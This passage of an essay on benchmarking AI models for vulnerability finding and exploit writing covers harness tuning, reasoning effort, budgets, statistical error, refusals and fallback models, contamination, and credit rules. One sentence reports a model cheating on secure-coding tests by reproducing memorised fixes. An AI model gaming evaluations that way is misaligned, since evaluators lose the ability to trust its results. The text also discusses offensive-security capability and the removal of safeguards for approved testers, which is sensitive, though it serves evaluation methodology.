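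Studies outside security disagree about whether a prompt optimised for one model helps another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts improved the receiving model in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher with one borrowed prompt than it had with any prompt optimised for it. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that prompts evolved on one small model, Qwen3-8B, kept much of their benefit on models from other families. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured an average change of −1.4% when models borrowed each other's prompts on a test of whether one statement follows from another. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents* had predicted that prompts would transfer if they described the structure of a task, but not if they exploited one model's response to certain phrases. That may explain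 the disagreement, since a test of inference has little structure for a prompt to describe.

All of these studies tuned prompts or something close to them. MetaVul's detector had no tools, received one function at a time and answered once, so it could not ignore a tool or run out of steps. XBOW, depthfirst and the Conduit scan ran into those problems. Someone checking a swap for this bias should probably spend more time on the limits and tools than on the prompt's wording.

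### Reducing the bias

A minimal harness has less to tune to any one model. *Harness as a Language* (2026) argues for a small, flexible loop that has as few built-in assumptions as possible and lets the model construct its own workflow. Galea Curmi and Wilde chose mini-SWE-agent for their open-weight models partly because it has no vendor additions. Such a harness takes little work to build, but tests that use it can underestimate what a model can do, as happened to GPT-5.5 with the plain runner on ExploitBench.

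A minimal harness can also favor some models over others, because developers train models inside particular harnesses and the models learn their conventions. It is neutral only between models that are equally used to working in one. *DCAS* (2026) tested open models trained on records of work in OpenHands. One of them, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. A Qwen3 model of the same size without this training dropped less, from 25.2% to 14.0%. One model trained on a mixture of harnesses still solved only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Commercial developers also train models for particular harnesses on purpose. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that the company trained the model to "natively understand" its own Grok Bot harness.

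*Equal tuning for each model* means giving each model its own harness and putting the same effort into tuning each one. The work grows with every model added. In MetaVul, one full tuning run took more than 6,000 calls to the detector, and the effort was still unequal. DeepSeek V4 Flash got all 15 rounds, while Opus 4.6 got four because it used up the researchers' subscription. Effort is also hard to equate in principle, since the same number of rounds can take very different amounts of money and attention.

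The tuning may not achieve much either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned harnesses automatically on one set of command-line tasks and tested them on another. Scores changed by +1.2 points for Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. *Bad Genius* (2026) warns that an optimiser can also produce large but misleading gains by learning shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark. Holding back some of the benchmark's tasks won't expose these shortcuts. If one model exploits them better than another, tuning the harness equally for each model replaces the old bias with a new one.

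Equal tuning changes the harness along with the model, so even when it works, the result compares the best configuration a team could build around each model. The owner of a finished harness can't tell from this comparison what a new model would add.

A team can tune the harness with model C, which is left out of the comparison, and then compare A and B in it. *HarnessCompass* (2026) takes similar steps with a coding harness, using GPT-5.4 in every role during tuning and then checking whether the tuned harness also works with other models. This approach requires one tuning run with a good model, which the study can then no longer rank fairly. Both A and B will probably score somewhat below their best.

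The remaining risk is that C resembles A more than it resembles B. The largest transfer in MetaVul was from one Claude model to another. If that is typical, a harness developed with an older Claude would give a new Claude an advantage over a GPT model. But one pair is weak evidence, and *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the best prompt templates fail to transfer even within a model family. Developing the harness with two models from companies outside the comparison would be safer, but would cost about twice as much.

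A team that doesn't want to build its own harness can choose an existing one by how well it suits all the models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) rates a harness by comparing each model's score in it with that model's best score in any harness tested. This requires testing every model in every harness first, and the ratings may not hold on other benchmarks. For example, Kimi in Codex did worse than expected on one of the paper's benchmarks and better than expected on another.

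Naming the model a harness was developed with takes one sentence in a report. It removes none of the bias, but it shows readers which way the bias probably runs. If a new model wins in a harness built around its predecessor, it is probably better, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. If it loses there, as Opus 4.7 first did at XBOW, the result is weak evidence until someone has adjusted the harness. When the harness was built around the new model, a small lead is weak evidence that the model is better, but a loss is strong evidence that it is worse.

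It can be hard to state accurately which model a harness was tuned to. A harness in use for a year may carry corrections for three or four successive models, and its developers may not remember which correction was for which model. They could still list the models and say which one they used last.

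## Reasoning effort, budgets and repeat runs

Two models can run in the same harness, tuned to neither, while one is allowed to reason for much longer than the other. Changing the reasoning effort can affect the results more than changing the model.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and three other models in OpenHands on a 300-task CyberGym sample, first with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5) and then with it on. GPT-5's score jumped, which is the clearest example of reasoning effort affecting results.

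| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.7% | 4.7% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 43 tasks and Sonnet 4 gained 5. Sonnet 4 therefore went from 10.0 points (30 tasks) ahead of GPT-5 to 2.7 points (8 tasks) behind, with the same runner and the same limit of 100 rounds. Reasoning certainly eliminated Sonnet 4's lead, which was far too large to be luck. It may not have put GPT-5 ahead, because a lead of 8 tasks could easily be luck.

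The two models also got different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 ran at its "high" setting, while Wang and colleagues capped the Claude models' reasoning at 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. Sonnet 4 might have gained more with a higher cap. Effort has no common unit, because each developer defines "high" for itself. Even two GPT models used very different numbers of tokens at that setting on BB Arena.

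*SWE-Test* varied the reasoning effort of one model, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, on its 60 branch-reaching tasks, with and without feedback on how close the latest input came to reaching the branch.

| Effort setting | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

At its default setting, GLM-5.1 came last of the seven models that *SWE-Test* ran in Claude Code with feedback. At high effort, it would have come third if the other six had stayed at their defaults. The extra thinking mainly helped the model take the branch once it had reached the right function. Between low and high effort, the number of attempts that failed at this step fell from 32 to 23, while the number that never reached the function hardly changed.

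With only 60 tasks, the smaller differences mean little. Without feedback, for example, medium effort did worse than low by only two tasks. The default setting did worse than all three named settings in both versions, so either it involves less thinking than "low" or chance shifts these scores by several tasks.

Two runs that look like repeats can also differ in reasoning effort. In the comparison of 24 configurations on Conduit, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 at high effort the first time and at maximum effort the second time. Confirmed flaws rose from 35 to 64 with Opus 4.8 but fell from 68 to 62 with Opus 4.6. One run per model at each setting is too few to tell how much of either change was due to effort.

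### Equal rounds, tokens, time or money

Even with matched effort, the evaluator has to decide when an attempt ends. An "equal budget" can mean equal rounds, tokens, time or money, and the choice can determine which model wins, even when both would solve the task without a limit.

| | Model A needs | Model B needs | Limit | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 40 | 120 | 100 | A only |
| Tokens | 2.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | B only |
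| Time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | B only |
| Money | $3 | $6 | $4 | A only |

These figures are invented, but real models differ in all four ways. A limit on rounds favours a model that does a lot in each one, which is why Opus 4.7 looked weak at XBOW until the company counted tokens. GPT-4.1 in OpenHands ran far more than 100 commands in its 100 rounds on CyberGym because it often chained several together. A limit on rounds also does not cap thinking, so GPT-5 could think for longer in each round at high effort than at minimal effort, with the same number of rounds.

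A token count includes the tokens a model uses for reasoning, but developers divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens is not the same amount of text for every model. The time a model needs depends partly on how fast the provider's servers are that day. Customers care about money, but if models are compared by cost, a price cut can change the ranking without any change in the models.

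In the Conduit results, GLM-5.3 found the most flaws per run, averaging 121.0 at a cost of about $105. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 for about $12, and its two runs together found 130 distinct flaws for about $23. Luna therefore comes out ahead if each model has $105 to spend. The prices are partly estimates and exclude the cost of reviewing the reports, which grows with every run.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always cost more. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the patches for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and asked for inputs that trigger the original bugs. They compared GPT-5.1 Codex Max at extra-high effort with GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort, so both the model and the effort changed.

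| | Codex Max, extra-high effort | Codex, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced | 56 | 47 |
| Average cost per bug attempted | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Average time per bug attempted | 19.3 minutes | 33.8 minutes |
| Longest successful attempt | 33.9 minutes | 127.6 minutes |

The configuration with higher reasoning effort was cheaper and faster. Failed attempts cost more than twice as much as successful ones in both configurations, so a model that fails less often saves money even if it uses more reasoning effort.

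Pu and colleagues allowed ten hours per attempt and set no spending limit. The longest attempt took about five hours, so the time limit never affected a result. A 34-minute limit would have removed at least one of the medium-effort model's successes and none of Codex Max's, widening the nine-bug gap between them. A comparison of what two models can do should use limits that few attempts reach.

CyberGym's limit of 100 rounds was much tighter. Nearly half of Sonnet 4's attempts ended in failure between rounds 80 and 100. Wang and colleagues argue that more rounds would have added little, because most of Sonnet 4's successes came between rounds 20 and 80. That is reasonable for Sonnet 4, but a model that works in smaller steps might have succeeded later.

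### How large a gap could be luck

When two models attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail do not separate them. Among n tasks, let b be the number that only model A solves and c the number that only model B solves. Then:

- A's lead = (b − c) / n
- Standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error measures how much the lead would typically vary by chance. A lead of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence of a real difference. The standard error is calculated here with a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) applies the method to 60 matched pairs of hospital patients and gets a standard error of 8.4 points on a 20-point difference in death rates.

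Cybench and BountyBench each have 40 tasks. Suppose that on one of them, model A solves 8 tasks that B misses and B solves 4 that A misses, so A leads by 10 points. The quantity under the root is 12 − 16/40 = 11.6, so the standard error is √11.6/40, or 8.5 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points in B's favour to 27 in A's. If the two models were equally good, the 12 tasks that only one of them solved would still split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time.

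If the proportions were the same on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, only A would solve about 301 of them and only B about 151. A's lead would still be 10 percentage points, but the standard error would fall to 1.4 points, so luck would no longer be a plausible explanation for the lead.

A reader needs b and c to use the formula, but most papers publish only each model's total. The totals are enough for a rougher estimate that treats the two sets of results as independent. This gives a standard error of 3.3 points for GPT-5's 2.7-point lead over Sonnet 4 with reasoning on. The paired standard error is probably smaller, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the paired error for this reason.

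The formula can also give too small an error when tasks come in groups. For example, a model that understands one bug in GNU Binutils will probably do better on the many other Binutils bugs in CyberGym. On three tests of reading and mathematics, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error of a single model's score between 1.1 and 3 times as large. Tripling the 1.4-point error would raise it to 4.2 points, which is still well below a 10-point lead but larger than a 3-point lead.

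### What a second run adds

The formula accounts for variation between runs even when each model has run only once, because that variation has already affected b and c. It also accounts for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. Only repeat runs can show how much of the error comes from each source.

Pu and colleagues ran their extra-high-effort configuration twice on all 100 kernel bugs. It reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, including 11 reproduced only in the first and 7 only in the second. For these results, the formula gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference between runs. The 4-point difference is smaller than that, so it would correctly count as noise even if the two runs had been labelled as different models.

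The formula treats each task (or group of tasks) as a separate draw, so it fails when luck affects a whole run at once. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash found 77 flaws in its first run on Conduit and 110 in its second, an unexplained rise. It found 19 flaws only in the first run and 52 only in the second. Applied to all 265 flaws in the study, the formula gives a standard error of about 8 flaws, so the difference of 33 is four standard errors. By the usual standard that is a significant difference, even though both runs used the same model.

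Of the 21 configurations whose settings stayed the same, at least four differed from their own repeat by more than two standard errors, when chance should produce about one. Something that affects many files together could explain this, such as a temporary problem at the provider or an early decision about how thoroughly to search. For large scans, the spread between complete runs therefore estimates the error better than the standard-error formula does, although two runs give only a rough estimate of that spread.

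Repeat runs also reduce the error, up to a point. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and running every task four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks would reduce it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs in code evaluation, calls this limit a variance ceiling. Even with repeat runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the study's leaderboard were too close to separate.

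Repeat runs help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because much of the error from the choice of tasks affects both models equally and cancels out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually caused more error than the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results and averaging over runs cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

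Some gaps between models are too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which has 849 tasks in proving software correct, three runs of one configuration scored 41%, 39% and 39%, while neighbouring models were 13 to 33 points apart and their order never changed. The gaps of 142 tasks between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, and of 782 exploits between OpenAI's two models on the Linux kernel, are also too large, but ordinary variation could explain the one-lab lead on BB Arena.

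### Which bugs each model finds

Models that find the same number of bugs can find different bugs. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 had the widest coverage, but its two runs together found 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%). The 38 flaws that only one model found make up 14.3% of the total.

A study by the security company Echo appears to show a far greater difference. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, using the same framework and validation process. The models made 446 reports. Echo then removed repeats and false alarms, leaving 121 distinct potential issues.

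| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| All three models | 1 |
| Two models | 20 |
| One model | 100 |

Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie argues that a defender who relies on one model might never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. That follows only if different models find different bugs. Two runs of the same model might also find different bugs, because runs vary. Testing Echo's reading therefore requires a control in which researchers run one model twice and compare the two sets of findings.

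The Conduit study has that control. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either. GLM-5.3 found 82 flaws in both runs and 160 in either, so its index is 0.51. Across the 24 configurations, the index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, with a median of 0.50, which means that half of the flaws from two runs appeared in only one of them.

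Other studies of repeat runs also find a lot of variation, though the amount depends on the task:

- The two kernel runs by Pu and colleagues had 45 bugs in common out of 63, an index of 0.71. Their agents knew which bug to look for, which leaves less room to wander.
- *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of one codebase, which produced 243 findings. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one.
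- In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells a code scanner, models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the scanner's own findings that the models matched at all, they matched 85% every time. Of their 161 other reports, half appeared only once.
- *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results over three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

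The Snyk result suggests that models find some bugs in almost every run and others by chance. A second run, like a second model, mostly adds bugs found by chance.

Echo's overlap between models is lower than any of these overlaps between runs of the same model. Adding up the three pairs of models gives 23 shared issues out of 263, an index of about 0.09. Snyk's extra reports, the least repeatable findings in its test, come to about 0.37 by the same calculation. This is some evidence that Echo's models differed in what they found by more than run-to-run variation.

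But at least three other things could have lowered Echo's figure. Mitchell reports no repeat run of any model, so the overlap between runs of the same model on these projects is unknown and may also have been low. The models may also have done unequal amounts of work, since Mythos 5.1 cost $303, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and GLM-5.3 $22. Finally, a model that finds few bugs can't overlap much with one that finds many. In CyberGym's search of 431 projects, for instance, GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, so their index could have been 0.32 at most, and it was actually 0.16.

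The models also disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability. All three noticed one issue that GLM-5.3 rated critical and Mythos 5.1 rated high, but GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. It would therefore be counted as a reported vulnerability for only two of the models. Later testing rated its severity as low. It is unknown how many of the 100 issues reported by only one model were also noticed by another model that didn't consider them vulnerabilities.

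The Conduit figures are also less striking than they first appear, because the 265 flaws come from 48 runs and only two of those runs used GLM-5.3. More runs would have raised its 60.4%, perhaps by a good deal. In the ten identical scans, which all used the same model, three runs together found only 75.8% of what all ten found. Adding up the 24 models' two-run totals also shows that each flaw was found by about eight models on average, so most of the flaws were hardly specific to one model.

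The 38 flaws that only one model found are the best candidates for a real difference between models. Luck would be enough to explain a flaw that the model found in only one of its two runs, but it would be an unlikely explanation if the model found the flaw in both runs while the other 23 models missed it in all of theirs. Galea Curmi and Wilde do not report how many of the 38 were found in both runs.

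*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps, hints that agents have stable preferences for particular vulnerabilities. It ran every configuration twice on each app. Many triggered a vulnerability on only one attempt, and on Nextcloud Talk only one of the eight configurations that succeeded did so twice. But when a configuration succeeded twice and the vulnerabilities could be identified, it triggered the same ones in 42 of 44 cases. Luck seems to have affected whether an agent succeeded much more than which vulnerability it triggered. However, some of these apps may have only one or two vulnerabilities within reach, in which case any model would have triggered the same ones.

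A team with money for two scans can use the same model for both or switch models for the second. On Conduit, a second run of GLM-5.3 added an average of 39 flaws to those found in the first. A different model would be the better choice only if it added more than 39 at the same cost and after the same review. Galea Curmi and Wilde's data could be used to make this comparison for every pair of models, but the totals they published are not enough.

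## Refusals, bugs seen in training, and scoring

Even with equal reasoning effort and budget, a model can score only on the tasks it attempts. A model that declines half of a benchmark and solves 60% of the rest scores 30%, the same as a model that attempts every task and solves 30%.

Refusals have two sources. Developers train models to turn down some requests. Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that block requests that look dangerous. A provider can switch off its classifiers for an approved customer, but the trained refusals remain because they are part of the model.

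Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym's main experiments with safeguards disabled, through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved researchers, to measure what the models could do. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks under these conditions. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked 88.2% of GPT-5.5's attempts before the agent had used a single tool. In the rest, the agent only explored its environment and made no progress towards an exploit. Refusals learned in training still occurred in the main experiments. GLM-5.1 declined 23 tasks, but solving all of them would have raised its successes only from 4 to 27, half of GPT-5.4's total.

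Refusals can also limit which models a study includes. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines. They used Claude Opus 4.6 because guardrails blocked the newer Claude models on the cloud service they had access to.

### When another model answers

A provider may pass a request to a different model instead of refusing it. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. It gave vetted partners Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that send security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. A team that replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in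 its bug finder would probably measure almost no effect from the swap, because it would mostly be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself.

Suppose the provider diverts a share r of the tasks. If the named model solves a share a of the tasks it keeps, and the fallback model solves a share b of the diverted ones, then:

Score = (1 − r)a + rb

When r is close to 1, the score belongs to the fallback model. When the provider refuses without a fallback, b is zero.

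Whether a tester notices the switch depends on how they access the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that answers from Claude Code did not mention the switch. Evaluators could find it only by searching the logs, where it had its own entry. Through Anthropic's programming interface, the switch happens only if the customer turns on fallback, and the response includes the name of the model that wrote it, which a test harness can check.

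Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, so a harness that doesn't check for refusals may treat it as an empty answer. The page also explains that after one fallback, the interface can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a step early in an attempt is flagged, a model the tester did not choose could therefore do most of the work. Inspect, the UK AISI's testing tool, records refusals and the policy area behind them, which makes such cases easier to find.

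Testers have dealt with blocked tasks in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| How the tester treats a blocked task | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | How much of this work will the released model do by itself? |
| Counts the fallback model's answer | What will a customer with fallback switched on get? |
| Leaves it out | How do models compare on the tasks that the released model accepts? |
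| Removes the safeguards before testing | What can the model do for an approved user, or for an attacker who gets past the safeguards? |

How refusals are scored can affect the result more than which model is tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, so leaving out blocked tasks would leave almost no security questions to score. Removing the safeguards comes closest to measuring ability, but still underestimates it if the model itself was trained to refuse.

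### CyberBench with and without security access

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) counts refusals as failures. It has 60 tasks in which an agent must write a PoC without being given a description of the bug, and 56 in which it must patch a bug. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Readers can switch to a second score that also counts tasks answered by a fallback model as failures. The November results list some models under both ordinary access and an access programme for security work.

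| Model | Ordinary access | Security access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | 74.58% | 19.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.91% | 70.30% | 8.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | 72.98% | −3.33 |

In the last row, Vals AI lists the second score as "Daybreak Blue", the name of an OpenAI access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol is the likeliest model behind it, but that is a guess. On 116 tasks, the difference between two scores like these has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so only the gap for Opus 5.5 is clearly too large to be chance. Refusals and fallbacks are the obvious explanation for that gap.

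That gap is large enough to reverse the result of an upgrade. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.36% under ordinary access, so a customer without approval for security access would lose 10.0 points by moving to Opus 5.5. With security access, Opus 5.5 scored 9.2 points higher than that same Opus 5 result. The 10.0-point loss is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at security work. The 9.2-point lead may also be a poor measure of the difference in ability, because Opus 5 has classifiers too and might score higher with security access.

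GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, far below GPT-6 Sol's 77.98%. Its tests took about 4 minutes on average, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Sol. Either frequent refusals or giving up early would produce that pattern. Vals AI publishes refusal counts alongside the scores, so readers can use its data to determine which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's ordinary and cyber models

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to reduce refusals. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them, while the previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its completion rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all of Sol's refusals in this test must come from its training.

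Refusals don't seem to explain most of the benchmark gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, because if they did, GPT-5.6-Cyber should score higher on every benchmark. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding severe zero-days. But on ExploitBench, with the standard limit of 300 rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did best, and doubling the limit narrowed its lead without eliminating it.

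GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of the requests in the refusal test but won ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark, so it evidently accepts most of the benchmark's tasks. The refusal test contains bare requests for dangerous tools, such as one that gets around the password store on a Mac, while a benchmark agent works on a known bug in a sandbox. The refusal rate on one set of requests is a poor guide to the rate on another. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote 166 kernel exploits in OpenAI's pipeline, probably because the pipeline made requests of a kind that the model accepts. Looser outer safeguards are unlikely to be enough to explain this, since they changed its refusal rate very little.

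Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber can't show how much of their ExploitGym gap is due to refusals, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to write exploits. Isolating the effect of refusals would require a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained only to refuse less. A simpler check is to count the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol refused and assume it would have solved them all, which gives an upper bound on how much of the gap refusals could explain.

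### Bugs that a model may have read about

A model may also score well because it memorized a bug during training. CyberGym's bugs and patches have all been public since April 2025 or earlier. A model trained later may have been trained on more of them, so when a newer model replaces an older one, the change in score can reflect memory as well as skill.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by splitting CyberGym's bugs at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

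| Model | Success on bugs public before the cutoff | Success on bugs public after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later bugs, and chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect, but the evidence is weak because the later groups are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12.5% is based on 11 successes, and its true rate on such bugs could plausibly be from 6% to 21%.

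There is a better reason not to worry about the 2025 comparisons. The cutoffs of these four models differ by at most 54 bugs. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved all 54 from memory and GPT-4.1 none of them, that would still add only 3.6 points to Claude's lead. (One model may also remember more than another from the same data, which a split by date cannot detect.)

This check doesn't work for models whose training data extends past April 2025, because CyberGym has no later bugs to test them on. If such a model replaces GPT-4.1, there are 142 bugs (9.4% of the benchmark) that only the newer model could have read about. The newer model may also have read about CyberGym itself.

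Giving GPT-4.1 the patch and the patched code raised its CyberGym score by 4 points, so remembering every patch perfectly might have helped that model about as much in that harness. A stronger model might benefit more from the same knowledge, and remembering an input that triggers the bug would help far more than remembering the patch.

Memory matters more when the task is to write the fix. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks in writing secure code and confirmed cheating on 38 of them (19%), almost all of it from memorised fixes. This was the most cheating it had recorded since it tightened its prompts to prevent it. The rate doesn't apply to CyberGym, where the agent has to build an input rather than repeat a patch, but it should worry anyone who compares models from different generations on patching old bugs.

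Other benchmarks have been hard to use for any before-and-after comparison. *KEX-bench*, from *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), has only three distinct flaws that became public after the tested models' cutoffs. Because these also differ from the older flaws in platform and difficulty, the paper does not calculate a difference between the two groups. It also found no cutoff date from the developer for one model, Kimi K2.5.

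*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested whether agents can filter out false alarms from a code scanner. On bugs 10 to 12 months newer than the model's training data, the agent scored 95.5% on F1, which combines the share of real bugs it keeps with the share of kept reports that are real. This is good evidence of skill rather than memory, but it doesn't measure how much remembering bugs from training would raise the score, because there was no matching set of older bugs from the same projects.

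The most useful figure for a model swap is the difference between the two models' success rates on bugs newer than both models' training data. In the CyberGym results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-4.1 by 2.2 percentage points on bugs from before their training cutoffs and by 6.9 points on bugs from after them. Memory of the training data would not produce a larger lead on the later bugs, but the two models had only 19 successes in total on those bugs, far too few to be conclusive.

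### Bugs that no model could have read about

Testers can avoid bugs that models saw in training by using unpublished ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this with Conduit, but they point out that the models' training data may still have included its source code or similar defects from elsewhere. Conduit's flaws are also listed only if at least one model found them, so the test doesn't penalize models for flaws they all missed. The method works only once per bug, since the next generation of models can be trained on whatever testers disclose.

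Private tasks, such as BB Arena's labs and Vercel's secret codebase, stay useful longer. But outsiders can't check their quality, and testing a model over the internet sends the tasks to its provider. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on those terms. Storing a task doesn't mean training on it, but the tester has to trust the provider not to train on what it stores.

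CyberBench uses public bugs that are newer than CyberGym's. This takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but it keeps models from having seen the bugs in training only until developers train on later data, so the testers have to keep collecting new bugs.

Another option is to create new flaws for the test. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe ZeroDayBench as scoring agents on finding and patching 22 novel critical vulnerabilities, but Lee and colleagues list it among benchmarks built from real, publicly catalogued flaws. Both descriptions could be right if its makers adapted known flaws to new code, though a model might then still recognise the originals. Flaws created for a test may also be easier or harder to find than those programmers introduce by accident.

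ZeroDayBench is also limited by its size. It has 22 tasks, so a four-task lead amounts to 18 percentage points but could easily be luck.

### Crediting only the chosen bug

Benchmarks built on known bugs usually give credit only for the listed bug, so an agent that finds a different real bug fails the task. Galea Curmi and Wilde object that such a score measures how often a model finds a selected bug, not how much it can discover.

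In ExploitGym, this rule cuts the measured gain from replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 by more than half. GPT-5.4 captured 65 flags and got credit for 54, while GPT-5.5 captured 210 and got credit for 120. The gain is therefore 66 tasks under the official rule and 145 if any route to the flag counts. The ExploitGym team read the transcripts and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was given. Less often, it had decided that the given bug was unexploitable and looked for another.

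The team used the stricter rule because it keeps the comparison controlled and suits a defender who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is. Agents may also already know of other flaws in old software, so some of the extra successes could come from memory. But 145 is the more relevant number for estimating what an attacker could do with GPT-5.5, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

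Scoring also requires deciding which bug an exploit used. ExploitGym gave most successful attempts to two AI judges, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only a Claude judge scored the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a check against human experts, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes, while the Claude judge wrongly credited 2 of the 28 exploits that used a different bug. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly credited, far too few to explain its lead of 37 over GPT-5.5.

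An automatic rule can distort scores more. Manual review confirmed 464 successes across SEC-bench Pro's six configurations. Lee and colleagues calculated that a rule like CyberGym's, which requires a crash before the patch and none after it, would have rejected 204 of them. Sometimes the patched program still crashed by a related path or stopped with a harmless error, and sometimes the test machine failed.

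The rule would have penalized the strongest configuration, GPT-5.5 in Codex, the most. On the Linux kernel and V8, it would have rejected 87 of that configuration's 155 successes (56%), compared with 38% of all other configurations' successes. Counting every crash, by contrast, is too lenient. On V8, GPT-5.5 in Codex leads Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 16 bugs if any crash counts and by 26 after review, because more of Opus 4.6's crashes were unrelated to the target.

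Lee and colleagues use an AI judge that reads the results from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program. It did much better than either rule, wrongly accepting 4 attempts and missing 13 real successes. But it still credits only the chosen bug. Work on the benchmark uncovered two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. An agent that submitted either of them would have failed its task.

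### Severity and report quality

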